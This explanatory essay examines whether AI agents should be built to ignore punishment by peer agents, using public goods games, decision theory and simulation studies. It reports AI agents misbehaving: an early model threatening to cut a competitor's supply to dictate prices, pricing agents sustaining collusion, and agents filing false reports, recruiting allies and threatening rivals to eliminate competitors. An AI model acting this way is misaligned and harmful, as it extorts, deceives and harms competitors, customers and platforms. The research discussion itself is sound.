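# Designing AI agents that do not yield to punishment by other agents

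## Peer sanctions and the agent that ignores them

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model (LLM), that plans a step towards a goal, takes it, observes the result and repeats. Most agents act for a person or organisation, called the principal, such as a retailer that wants cheap stock or a person who wants a trip booked. When agents with different principals share a market, a platform or a common resource, one agent's conduct can harm the others, and they can respond by punishing that agent. A peer sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another of equal standing because of something the other did or refuses to do. The target is the agent that receives the penalty or is threatened with it.

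Designers have some choice about how an agent reacts to punishment by its peers. A sanction-sensitive agent changes its conduct when punishment makes that conduct a worse option than the alternative. An unresponsive agent behaves the same way whether or not its peers punish it, although the punishment still harms it or its principal. The case for building unresponsive agents, and for announcing publicly that they are unresponsive, resembles the case for refusing to pay ransoms. Kidnappers have less reason to kidnap if they know they won't be paid.

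Here, words like "punish" and "refuse" describe behaviour and its effects, and imply nothing about what goes on inside the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention in describing agents that negotiate or collude.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect current trends to lead to a vast economy of AI agents that trade with one another too fast for humans to oversee directly. But when Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for an Australian government department, they found that as of mid-2026 organisations still rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Most of the evidence on how agents punish each other therefore comes from simulations.

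### How one agent can punish another

The simplest sanction is to refuse to deal. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) simulates a market in which a seller agent delivers high or low quality, and a buyer agent can take a customised product, take a standard one or decline to buy. Declining costs the seller one sale. The buyer can also report the seller by posting a message to a permanent log that every later agent can read. Those agents cannot observe the seller's conduct directly and may have little else to judge it by, so a report can cost the seller many sales.

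Channels for such reports already exist outside the laboratory. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents, and *AgentValve* (2026) reports that its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. One of its registries lets agents file feedback on other agents. The scores are easy to move. In measurements that *AgentValve* cites, a single top-value record lifted the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each blockchain in the study. A target with a second identity could probably repair its score easily, so a bad report in the registry looks like a weak sanction for now. Agents also pass judgement less formally. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared online communities of people and of AI agents, and found that the agents' talk about absent third parties shared some features with human gossip, including its concern with norms, but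 had less of the back-and-forth in which people settle what to think of someone.

An agent can also slow a peer down by answering its requests late or putting them behind everyone else's, and several agents can shut a peer out by all refusing to deal with it. An agent has made this kind of threat in simulation. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply to dictate the competitor's prices.

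Platforms have similar tools. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes trust scores that make a low-scoring agent less likely to win high-value transactions, and exclusions that grow longer with repeated violations. *Internal vs. External* (2026) distinguishes administrative penalties like these, which come from whoever runs the system, from costly peer-to-peer punishment, in which an agent voluntarily gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another agent's. A platform may punish because its terms require it to, but a peer has to find the loss worthwhile, and a policy of ignoring peer punishment is meant to make it less so. The distinction is less clear in practice, because peers can file the reports that a platform uses to compute its trust scores.

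### Why an agent may face punishment for doing as it was told

An agent can attract sanctions without malfunctioning. Reid and colleagues give the example of several agents that share a pool of credits for an online service. The pool refills once a day, and each agent uses the service whenever doing so advances its own task. The credits run out early, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. The heaviest user is the obvious one to punish, but it may also be the agent that followed its instructions most diligently. Restraint by one principal does not solve the problem, because less restrained competitors take what it leaves when they interact repeatedly.

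The principal may not know what its agent is doing. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between specification and execution, where an agent settles on a strategy while it runs that nobody asked for. When peers punish the agent for this, the principal suffers late deliveries and lost deals over conduct it never ordered.

Yielding therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for the principal. An agent that responds to every sanction will sometimes drop conduct that its principal would have been embarrassed to discover. But any peer willing to spend resources on punishing the agent can also make it drop conduct that its principal wanted and was entitled to.

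### The public goods game with punishment

Economists study peer sanctions mostly through the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, whatever each of them put in. In symbols, a member's payoff is

(e − c) + αC/N

where e is the money the member starts with, c is its own contribution, C is the group's total contribution, N is the number of members, and α is the multiplier, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N. Because α is larger than 1, the group does best when everyone contributes everything. Because α is smaller than N, each member gets back less than it puts in, and does best by contributing nothing. A member who takes its share of the pot without contributing is a free-rider.

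In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the game with seven LLM agents, each given 20 tokens, and a multiplier of 1.6. An agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Each agent ends with 32 tokens if all seven contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A lone free-rider among six full contributors does best, ending with about 47.4 tokens while the others get about 27.4 each.

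Punishment adds a second stage, in which members see what the others contributed and each may pay to reduce another member's payoff. In this version, every member of a group that allows sanctions gets a separate fund for them (which the figures above leave out), and each token spent from it removes 3 from the target. If each of the six contributors spends 1 token on the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with about 29.4, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. If one of the six keeps its token, the free-rider loses only 15 and again earns more than it would have by contributing, though by less than half a token. Each contributor wants the free-rider punished but would rather someone else paid for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma because it repeats the original problem at the level of enforcement.

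The arithmetic assumes that the free-rider compares 29.4 with 32 and changes its behavior. Some definitions of punishment include that assumption. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) start from a classic definition in biology, in which an individual cheats, the victim gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the cheat's, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the victim. By that definition, nobody could punish an unresponsive agent. The term "peer sanction" assumes nothing about the target's response, because that response is in dispute. It also includes merely withholding benefits, which Raihani and Bshary exclude because they prefer to reserve "punishment" for acts that reduce the punisher's own payoff, at least temporarily. Between trading agents the difference is often small, since an agent that refuses a profitable deal gives up its own share of the profit.

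### Ignoring punishment, escaping it and hitting back

An unresponsive agent takes the full loss from a punishment and carries on, so it is easily confused with an agent that punishment cannot hurt. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that an agent with a disposable identity can be abandoned and replaced easily, with little consequence for whoever controls it. Identities do seem easy to create. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An agent that can return under a new name loses little by being excluded, but it might give way at once to a sanction it could not escape. Peers can still harm an unresponsive agent, but they have no prospect of changing its conduct by doing so.

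Retaliating against punishment is different from not yielding to it. Raihani and Bshary find that among people punishment often provokes retaliation, and fear of retaliation may well deter a punisher. But an unresponsive agent need not threaten retaliation, and an agent that does retaliate may still yield eventually. Failing to retaliate doesn't show that an agent is unresponsive, either. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the punishment that LLM agents received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment they dealt out in the next, but this doesn't show whether they changed their contributions.

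An agent may also hold out only because the punishment is too small. If compliance means a loss of 5 for its principal and the sanction means a loss of 3, an agent that responds to sanctions will still refuse. If a second punisher raises the loss from sanctions to 6, the agent will comply. An observer who saw only the first punishment could not distinguish this agent from one that would never comply.

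### The purchasing agent

Suppose an agent buys stock for a retailer and sets its resale prices. It shares a marketplace with four peers that do the same for competing retailers. All five order from suppliers through a common queue and trade surplus stock among themselves, which gives each a way to hold up the others' orders. A peer that slows the agent's orders loses 1 in business, and the delay costs the agent's principal 3. The peers want the agent to change something it does, which would cost its principal 2 a round.

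| What happens in a round | Cost to the agent's principal | Cost of punishing, to the peers together |
|---|---|---|
| The agent complies | 2 | 0 |
| The agent refuses and nobody punishes it | 0 | 0 |
| The agent refuses and one peer slows its orders | 3 | 1 |
| The agent refuses and all four slow its orders | 12 | 4 |

In one version, the agent floods the queue with speculative requests so that its orders go through first, and the peers demand that it stop. In the other, the agent sells below a minimum price that the peers follow, and they demand that it follow it too. Suppose too that the peers gain equally from compliance in both versions, so that the payoffs of all five agents are the same in each. The versions still differ in how compliance affects people who are not in the payoff table. A clear queue helps everyone who uses the marketplace, while a price floor benefits the peers at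 their customers' expense.

The queue demand is enforcement, which means punishing breaches of a rule to uphold it. The price-floor demand is extortion, because the peers threaten a harm they would have no reason to inflict except to gain a concession the agent does not owe them. An outside observer may find the two hard to tell apart, and the peers could describe the price floor as a rule of the market. Theoretical work that Raihani and Bshary cite shows that peer punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group, good or bad, so it could sustain either demand.

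Research on AI pricing covers cases closely similar to the price-floor version, with a price war as the usual punishment. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that a firm may pass up a profitable price cut because it expects its rivals to cut their prices in response. It is less clear whether AI agents actually do this. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests it by copying a running market, forcing one agent to deviate for a single period in one copy, and comparing its rival's behaviour across the two. Two trained agents earned the same profits when each played against itself, but only the one trained against a cheating rival punished deviations, and it did so weakly and in only four of nine training runs. The simulated electricity market in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) also gave mixed results. In one low-demand scenario, the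 other agents temporarily lowered their bids after a deviation, which reduced the deviator's gain, and then returned towards their earlier strategies. In a medium-demand scenario, the deviator kept its gain. The threat in the example is therefore realistic, but high prices alone don't show that any agent would punish a price-cutter.

A sanction-sensitive purchasing agent gives in to either demand, since a loss of 2 is smaller than a loss of 3. Suppose its designer instead commits it to refusing. A commitment fixes an agent's later conduct even where another choice would then serve it better. This one binds from the moment a peer starts to slow the orders, when giving in would save the principal 1 a round. If the designer announces the commitment and the peers find it credible, meaning that they believe it for good reason and act on it, would they stop?

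If the peers stop punishing after one round, the principal loses 3 once and avoids losing 2 in every round after that. If they never stop, the result is a standoff in which the principal loses at least 3 a round, instead of the 2 it would lose by complying, and each punishing peer keeps losing too. Even when ignoring punishment succeeds, it can harm others. A commitment that defeats the price floor protects the customers, but the same commitment applied to the queue lets the agent keep flooding it, which harms everyone else who uses the marketplace. The designer might prefer selective unresponsiveness, where the agent ignores the demand about prices but gives way on the queue, provided that it can recognise which demand it faces.

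## Why punishing an agent that will not change stops paying

Whether the four peers would leave the purchasing agent alone depends on why they slow its orders. If they do it only to make the agent comply, and they are sure that it won't, each delay loses them business and brings nothing back. The argument has four premises:

1. The peer punishes in order to change the target's conduct.
2. The peer believes that the target will not change.
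3. The peer is free to stop punishing, or not to start.
4. The peer gains nothing from what onlookers learn.

The peer therefore does not punish. This conclusion also depends on the peer losing something when it punishes, as it does in the marketplace. A peer that lost nothing by slowing the agent's orders could keep doing so indefinitely, even if it knew the agent would never comply.

### A blackmailer who can predict refusal

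*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) presents an idealized version of the argument in a problem called the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do $1 million of damage both to her and to her victim if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts perfectly whether the victim will pay, and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will.

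The blackmailer only targets people who, once the program is running, would pay because $1,000 is much less than $1 million. A victim who would refuse never receives the threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) treats the choice as one between policies, "always pay" or "never pay", which the agent compares without regard to whether a threat has already arrived. An agent that compares only the acts open to it after the threat will pay, and *Functional Decision Theory* points out that such an agent would gladly pay beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse. The purchasing agent's designer binds the agent to refuse in advance.

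Refusal can still be the better policy if the blackmailer sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time. The refuser then loses $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000. Once the error rate passes 0.1 percent, paying becomes cheaper. (The paper's own example of a rate at which the agent should pay is 0.011 percent, apparently a slip for 0.11 percent.)

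Peers in a marketplace can't predict each other nearly this well, and their punishments are much milder. The outcome there depends on what a punisher stands to gain.

### What a punisher gets back

Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, works this out for a public goods game that the same group plays repeatedly. Members contribute either a fixed amount or nothing, and can punish only those who contribute nothing, the defectors. The condition uses four quantities:

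- p is what one act of punishment costs the punisher.
- q is what that act costs the target.
- c is the net cost of contributing once, which is the contribution minus the contributor's own share of what it produces.
- b is the benefit that each other member gets from that contribution.

Roberts assumes that the target is a "responsive defector". It starts contributing when its losses from punishment exceed what it has spent, net, on contributing, and it stops again when the reverse is true. A punishment that costs the target q therefore leads to q/c extra contributions. Each of these is worth b to the punisher, so the punisher gets back qb/c in total, and punishing pays when

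qb/c > p

In a typical experiment, the multiplier is 2 and the group has three players. A contribution of 1 then gives 0.67 to every player, including the contributor, so b = 0.67 and c = 0.33. Punishment usually costs the punisher p = 1 and the target q = 3. The target's loss of 3 leads to nine extra contributions, so the punisher gets back 9 × 0.67 = 6 after spending 1.

A target that contributes once a round needs nine rounds to make those nine contributions, although the punisher recovers what it spent after two. The formula assumes that enough rounds remain and that the target isn't already contributing as much as it can. Roberts uses the first assumption to explain an earlier experiment in which punishment became profitable over 50 rounds but not over 10.

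The return on punishment also shrinks in larger groups, because each member gets a smaller share of any contribution. With the usual costs of punishment, Roberts calculates that the pot's multiplier must exceed 2 in a group of eight, and 5 in a group of 20, for punishment to return more than it costs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a game with seven LLM agents and a multiplier of 1.6. The same formula gives a return of about 0.89 tokens for each token spent on punishment in that game, so an agent that cared only about its own tokens would have had no reason to punish, even if the target was certain to yield.

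Roberts also ran simulations in which strategies that earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation. At the start nobody contributed or punished, but both strategies could appear by mutation. When defectors responded to punishment, punishers grew to about 51 percent of the population and the rate of cooperation reached 94 percent. When defectors did not respond, punishers stayed at about 0.1 percent and cooperation stayed at about 1 percent, hardly more than in a version without punishment.

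This supports the first half of the deterrence argument, that punishing unresponsive targets is a losing strategy. It is weaker evidence about a single unresponsive agent. Punishers in the simulation died out because they earned less, not because they noticed that their targets never changed. They also punished every defector in their group. If one unresponsive agent joined a population of responsive agents, about half of them punishers, the punishers would punish it every round. Being unresponsive protects an agent only if its peers can tell that it is unresponsive, which is why the second premise matters so much.

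### How sure the peer has to be

Roberts's defectors either always respond or never do. A peer in a real market will usually be unsure. Let r be the chance that the target yields. (Roberts uses the same letter for something else, the rate at which defectors receive punishment.) Roberts doesn't take this step, but it is simple arithmetic on his formula. If the target yields with probability r and otherwise does nothing, the average return is r times qb/c, and punishing pays when

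r × qb/c > p

With the typical values this becomes 6r > 1, so the punisher gains if the target yields more than one time in six. For every unit spent on punishment, the punisher gets back 1.2 units if the target yields one time in five, but only 0.6 if it yields one time in ten.

The same reasoning shows how unusual the Mechanical Blackmail is. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1 million if the victim refuses, so she must be more than 99.9 percent sure of payment for the threat to be worth making, and a small doubt deters her. A peer that loses little by punishing needs to be only 17 percent sure, so deterring it takes a much firmer reputation for refusing. Retaliation would raise that threshold. Roberts considers a case where the target hits back until both sides have lost equally, so that p and q are both 1. The return falls to 2, and punishing is then worthwhile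 only if the target yields more than half the time.

For the purchasing agent, p is 1, q is 3 and c, the loss from complying for one round, is 2. Suppose each round of compliance is worth 4 to each peer. By Roberts's rule, a responsive agent would comply for an average of one and a half rounds for each round in which one peer slowed its orders. That is worth 6 to the peer, so the threshold is again one in six. If the peers think the agent is less likely than that to give way, they have no reason to slow its orders.

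However, this depends heavily on how long the compliance lasts. Suppose the agent never yields, but one bad delay might lead the retailer to permanently change the agent's settings so that it complies. With 30 rounds left, that change would be worth 120 to each peer, and a one in a hundred chance of it would make the delay worth trying. The commitment then has to bind the principal as well as the agent.

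Whether punishment is worthwhile also depends on what the peer is unsure about. If the agent yields at random one time in ten, the peer loses 1 with each punishment and gains only 0.6 on average, so punishing isn't worthwhile. But suppose the peer instead thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent always yields. The first punishment has the same immediate average return, but if the agent yields, the peer learns that punishment works and can gain a net 5 from each further act. With even one more act to come, the first is worth a tenth of 6 + 5, or 1.1, which is more than the 1 the peer loses. So even an agent whose commitment most peers believe may face some punishment at the start.

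Even partial doubt about whether the target will yield helps it, because fewer peers then punish. Roberts considers a case where one punisher is enough and a second adds nothing, so each would rather leave the job to the other. If R is the return from a successful punishment, p is what a punisher loses by punishing, and x is the share of punishers, then a punisher ends up with R − p and a non-punisher with xR on average. The two do equally well when x = 1 − p/R. With p = 1 and R = 6, five in six peers punish. If the target yields only one time in five, the average return falls to 1.2 and the share of punishers falls to one in six.

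### How often targets yield

Estimates of r from experiments with people vary a lot with the setting. Raihani and Bshary cite studies in which defectors responded to light but not harsh punishment, or in early but not later rounds. People were also less likely to cooperate after a punishment if they had seen the other players' earnings rather than contributions. A meta-analysis that Raihani and Bshary cite found signs of publication bias towards studies in which punishment worked, so r may be lower than the published estimates suggest.

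People sometimes punish even when punishment seems not to work at all. In the experiment reported in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, one participant sends points to another, who decides how many to return. When the second participant returned too little, 44 percent of the senders paid to punish. The punished participants then returned less, did not send more in the next round, and were more likely to punish their partner in turn. Either the punishers misjudged how their partners would react, or they weren't punishing to get more cooperation, in which case the first premise would be false of them.

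LLM agents present a similar puzzle. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft that covers only Qwen 2.5 models, reports that adding punishment to a public goods game lowered final-round contributions at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20. In comparable experiments with people, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. At three of the model sizes, the agents also tended to punish those who had contributed more. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise, since a punisher that wanted higher contributions would be unlikely to target the most generous members. The targeting results changed with the model's size and the wording of the instructions, so they may not hold for other models.

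There is better evidence that an agent which reliably adapts will attract pressure. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each do better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate. They first trained an agent against a wide range of fixed strategies, and it learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to steer the first into cooperating on unfair terms, and took the larger share of the reward. The paper calls this "extortion", although it involves no explicit threat. The incentive is the same as in the market, because the second agent profited from knowing how to make the first one adapt.

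### Punishers that give up by design

According to the deterrence argument, a punisher will stop when punishment has no effect. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) build agents that do this in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. The agents use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. The method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), adds a neural network that learns which of another agent's actions would hurt the punisher most and classes them as defections. A second component decides whether to punish a defection based on whether past punishment has worked, and sets larger penalties for worse defections.

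The second component divides time into windows of equal length, numbered from 0. After each window it compares how often the target defected with what happened before. It counts punishment in that window as ineffective if the target defected at least as often as in the previous window, or about as often as its average over all earlier windows. If defection is already close to zero, it counts the punishment as effective, since it may be helping to keep things that way. In window m, the chance of punishing a defection is then

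1 − (ineffective windows among windows 1 to m − 1) / (m − 1)

Windows 0 and 1 count as effective by default because there is too little history to judge them, and the agent punishes every defection in both.

If the target always defects, the chance of punishment is still 1 in window 2, because the count includes only window 1. By window 3, one of the two windows in the count is ineffective, so the chance falls to 1/2. It falls to 1/3 in window 4 and continues as 1/(m − 1) in window m, never reaching zero. Over the first 101 windows, the target can expect about as much punishment as it would receive in seven windows if every defection were punished. Over the next 900, it can expect only about two more windows' worth.

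This would be a good result for the purchasing agent. Suppose each window is one round and a single peer follows this rule. The principal loses more at first if the agent refuses, but by the end of the seventh round it has lost about 12.9 on average, compared with 14 if the agent had complied. If all four peers follow the rule, it takes 37 rounds before refusing leaves the principal with a smaller total loss than complying.

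Because the rule weighs all past windows equally, an agent that complied for 50 windows before committing to refuse would have to hold out for about 50 more before the chance of punishment fell to half. If an unresponsive agent's conduct varied for unrelated reasons, the rule could also count an ordinary dip as a sign that punishment was working. If this happened in half of the windows, the chance of punishment would settle at about half instead of continuing to fall.

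### What the trials of APC can show

Tang and colleagues tested APC in a five-player public goods game and in four games on a grid. In the Coin Game, two agents each gain a point for any coin they collect, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. In a snowdrift game, four agents each gain 6 points whenever anyone clears a pile of snow, and the one that clears it loses 4. In a stag hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point or join at least one other to catch a stag worth 10 points, which they share. In the last game, 12 agents gather berries. Some of the agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently cuts the value of everyone's ordinary berries from 3 points to 1. In all of these trials, punishing reduced the punisher's score by as much as the target's.

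The main results come from self-play, in which agents that all use the same method train against one another. APC agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, clear the snow, hunt stags together and protect the berries. They earned more than agents trained by most of the seven alternative methods, or reached the same level sooner. Tang and colleagues then removed one component at a time to see how much each contributed to the collective reward.

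| Version of APC | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.96 | 439.283 |
| Chance of punishing a defection fixed at 1 | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |
| Defection detector left untrained | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |

The adaptive probability, which makes the agent give up on targets that don't respond, was the one component that made almost no difference. This doesn't show that giving up is useless, because in self-play every target is a learner that changes its behaviour to avoid penalties. Defections become rare, so it hardly matters what the agent would do about a target that kept defecting. The high scores in the table are also almost no evidence of how APC agents would treat a committed refuser, because they never trained with one.

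Weis and colleagues give another reason for caution about self-play. Their agents ended up defecting against each other when they trained only against another learner, but learned to cooperate when they spent half their games with fixed strategies. A population that includes agents that never adapt can therefore behave quite differently from one made up only of learners.

Tang and colleagues ran a smaller test with fixed opponents, in the public goods game and the stag hunt. Against an opponent that always defected, the complete APC agent punished often at first, then less and less. With the probability fixed at 1, it kept punishing. Of all the trials, this one comes closest to testing the deterrence argument, and the result fits it. But the designers built the rule for giving up into the agent, so the test shows only that the rule works as intended. It doesn't show that agents pursuing their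 own reward would learn such a rule themselves, or that a refuser could stop the punishment before it began. A better test would let agents learn when to punish and include committed refusers among their training partners.

The argument depends on the first premise, as one of the alternative methods shows. This method gives agents a bonus, separate from the game's own rewards, for punishing in line with a group consensus. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action the other took, and neither learned to collect coins. An unresponsive target could not have deterred them, because the bonus didn't depend on whether the target changed.

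## Punishers who are not trying to change the target

The deterrence argument assumes that a peer punishes to change the target's conduct and gains nothing from what onlookers learn. There is good evidence that people often punish to get better treatment. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) ran two similar studies in which students played a trust game for money. In the second, a student could split 100 points evenly with a partner or pass them all to the partner, which doubled them. The partner, actually a computer script, then returned either 100 points or only 25. A student who got 25 could spend 15 to take 165 from the partner, which left both with 10. The two then swapped roles for one more round.

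Students punished 64 percent of the partners who returned too little, regardless of whether the partner had a record of cheating other people. In the next round, students who had punished a partner cooperated with that partner about as readily as with one who had treated them well. Those who hadn't punished were far more likely to cheat the partner in turn. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that punishment is a form of bargaining, which people use on partners they intend to keep. Some of the pattern may come from differences between students, since a person who punishes unfairness may also be more inclined to play fair.

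If peers punish in order to bargain, they have no reason to punish an agent that can't be bargained with. But in this account their alternative to bargaining is to end the relationship, so an unresponsive agent might avoid having its orders slowed and lose its trading partners instead.

### Anger and revenge

An angry punisher may not care whether the target will change. *Credible Threats*, a draft paper by Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), models anger as a response to disappointment. In one version of the paper's game, the first player can either share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would always accept.

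In the model, the second player's frustration is the payoff he expected before she moved, minus the best payoff he can still get. He then values each outcome at

his money − θ × frustration × her money

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt her. If he was sure that she would share, his frustration after a grab is 13 − 3 = 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above about 0.018. If he was sure that she would grab, his frustration is 0 and he accepts, whatever his θ.

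In the experiment, 294 participants played 20 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, so punishing someone did little to improve the punisher's own later treatment. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message first. Without messages, second players still punished 30 percent of grabs. In the simplest version of the game, they punished 65 percent of grabs when it cost them $1, but only 8 percent when it cost them $5.

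First players shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after any other message. When a first player grabbed anyway, second players punished 43 percent of the time if they had made a threat and 18 percent if they had sent another message. People who send threats may simply be more punitive, but the difference remained when Dufwenberg and colleagues controlled for differences between individuals. Second players were also more likely to punish a grab if they had said beforehand that they expected the other player to share. This expectation did not affect the money at stake after the grab, so its link to punishment is the clearest sign that disappointment mattered.

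This suggests that a peer that threatens an unresponsive agent and expects it to give in is more likely to punish a refusal than a peer that expected the refusal from the start. The agent might therefore provoke less anger by announcing its policy before anyone threatens it. This is an inference from the model, because first players in the experiment could not announce anything. Holding out may also increase anger. In a longer version of the game, the first player could grab, receive a message and then grab again. Second players rated their anger at 3.2 out of 10 after the first grab and 5.4 after the second.

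Revenge, unlike the anger in this game, is a response to an earlier punishment. Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, put 96 students into groups of four for a public goods game. Each student contributed €1 or nothing. Five rounds of punishment followed, in which every cent a punisher spent took three from the target, and everyone could see who had punished whom. The students played three times in all, each time in a new group and with no information about their new partners' past behaviour. The contributions in each game came before all five rounds of punishment, so no punishment could change them.

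Fehl and colleagues define a vendetta as at least three punishments in a row between the same two players, each answering the last. They counted 71. When a contributor punished a non-contributor in the first round, a vendetta followed 23 percent of the time. After any other first punishment, such as a non-contributor punishing a contributor, one followed about half the time. Students started with €20 and gained or lost money during the game. Those who took part in vendettas finished with an average of €10.44, compared with €17.05 for those who did not.

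Some of this retaliation could have been an attempt to make the other player stop, which would fit the deterrence argument. Deterrence doesn't explain punishment in the last round, though. In the second and third games, when players could guess the number of rounds, about ten students per game spent heavily on punishment in the final round. Much of this spending repaid punishments from several rounds before, and these students had apparently waited until nobody could hit back.

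Vendettas need two participants, and 54 percent of those in the experiment ended because one player stopped. An agent that neither yields to punishment nor retaliates would therefore not keep a vendetta going. Others may still punish it for its original conduct, and refusing to yield does not reduce their anger about that conduct.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI agents, since the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* showed almost no sign of retaliating. But the other agents in a market have principals too, and an angry retailer could tell its agent to slow a competitor's orders.

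### Rivalry

A punisher may also want to finish ahead of the target. Paál and Bereczkei (2015) tested this in *Punishment as a Means of Competition* with 80 students, who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. From the sixth round, each student could reduce another player's total by up to 500 points, giving up one point for every four removed. The students could see one another's running totals, and their pay depended only on their final rank, with 5,000 forints (about €20) for first place, 3,000 for second, 2,000 for third and 1,000 for fourth.

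Suppose a player is second in the last round, 200 points behind the leader. If she gives up 100 points to reduce the leader's score by 400, she finishes 100 points ahead and earns 2,000 forints more. The leader's response doesn't matter, because the punisher profits from the damage itself.

Contributions fell over the course of the game and did not recover when punishment was introduced. Students' contributions predicted neither how much they punished nor how much they were punished. Students with less money than the rest of their group punished more, which fits rivalry, and the effect was significant in the last two rounds. The evidence about targets is weaker, since richer players received significantly more punishment in only one of the five rounds. The experiment also had no comparison group paid in the usual way, so it can't show that payment by rank caused the pattern.

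Refusing to yield has no effect on a rival that punishes to improve its relative position. In the marketplace example, a peer that slows the purchasing agent's orders loses 1 and makes the agent's principal lose 3. If the peer's principal cares about its position relative to that one competitor, it gains 2 on that measure. It would have the same reason to slow the orders if the agent complied. Refusing can still be the better policy because complying doesn't stop the punishment. The agent's principal loses 3 a round if the agent refuses, and 5 if it complies and the peer slows its orders anyway (2 from complying and 3 from the slowed orders).

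Rivalry can be hard to distinguish from enforcement by looking at who gets punished. In an ordinary public goods game, free-riders end each round with more money than contributors, so a player trying to win would punish the same people as a player trying to uphold a rule. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors, which could have been either enforcement or rivalry.

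### Removing the target

Expelling an agent ends its unwanted conduct even if the agent does not yield. A punisher that competes with the agent may profit from expelling it even when the agent did nothing wrong. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave language-model agents a way to expel other agents and studied how they used it.

The experiments used three simulated environments. In the first, agents wrote social media posts to market products, and simulated users voted for the posts they preferred. In the second, agents ran competing chatbot services. Two agents answered the same request, and the one whose answer got more votes from simulated users earned a point. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake where overfishing could destroy the stock. Each environment had its own rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, adapted from real policies. Each run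 lasted 15 rounds, and any agent could report any other for breaking the rules.

Only half of the agents in each run were meant to comply with the rules. Ye and Steinhardt created the other half in two ways. They trained some on examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with the three environments, because earlier research had found that such training can cause misconduct in unrelated tasks. They told others, in increasingly explicit prompts, to win at all costs or to use false reports as a weapon. A separate language model judged whether each agent had broken a rule.

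At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad examples filed many false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. The platform then removed compliant agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents mentioned using reports to eliminate competitors in their written reasoning, but no compliant agents did. In rare cases, a bad agent also tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened a competitor.

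In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. A marketing agent benefits when any competitor disappears, honest or not, while a fishing agent benefits most when the heaviest fisher disappears, and that agent is usually breaking the rules. This explanation doesn't cover agents told to win at all costs, which filed so many false reports about fishing that most agents were gone within three rounds.

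Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of making reports harder to abuse:

- **Checked.** A small language model checks each report, and the platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire.** The platform also removes any reporter whose report fails the check.
- **RepVote.** The platform keeps a reliability score for each reporter and gives more weight to reports from reliable ones.
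- **EscRepVote.** This works like RepVote, but false reports lower the score by more than accurate ones raise it, and each further false report counts for more than the last.

RepVote calculates a reporter's reliability as

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f is the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. When an agent files a report, its reliability is added to a suspicion score for the target, and the platform runs a check only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to join it.

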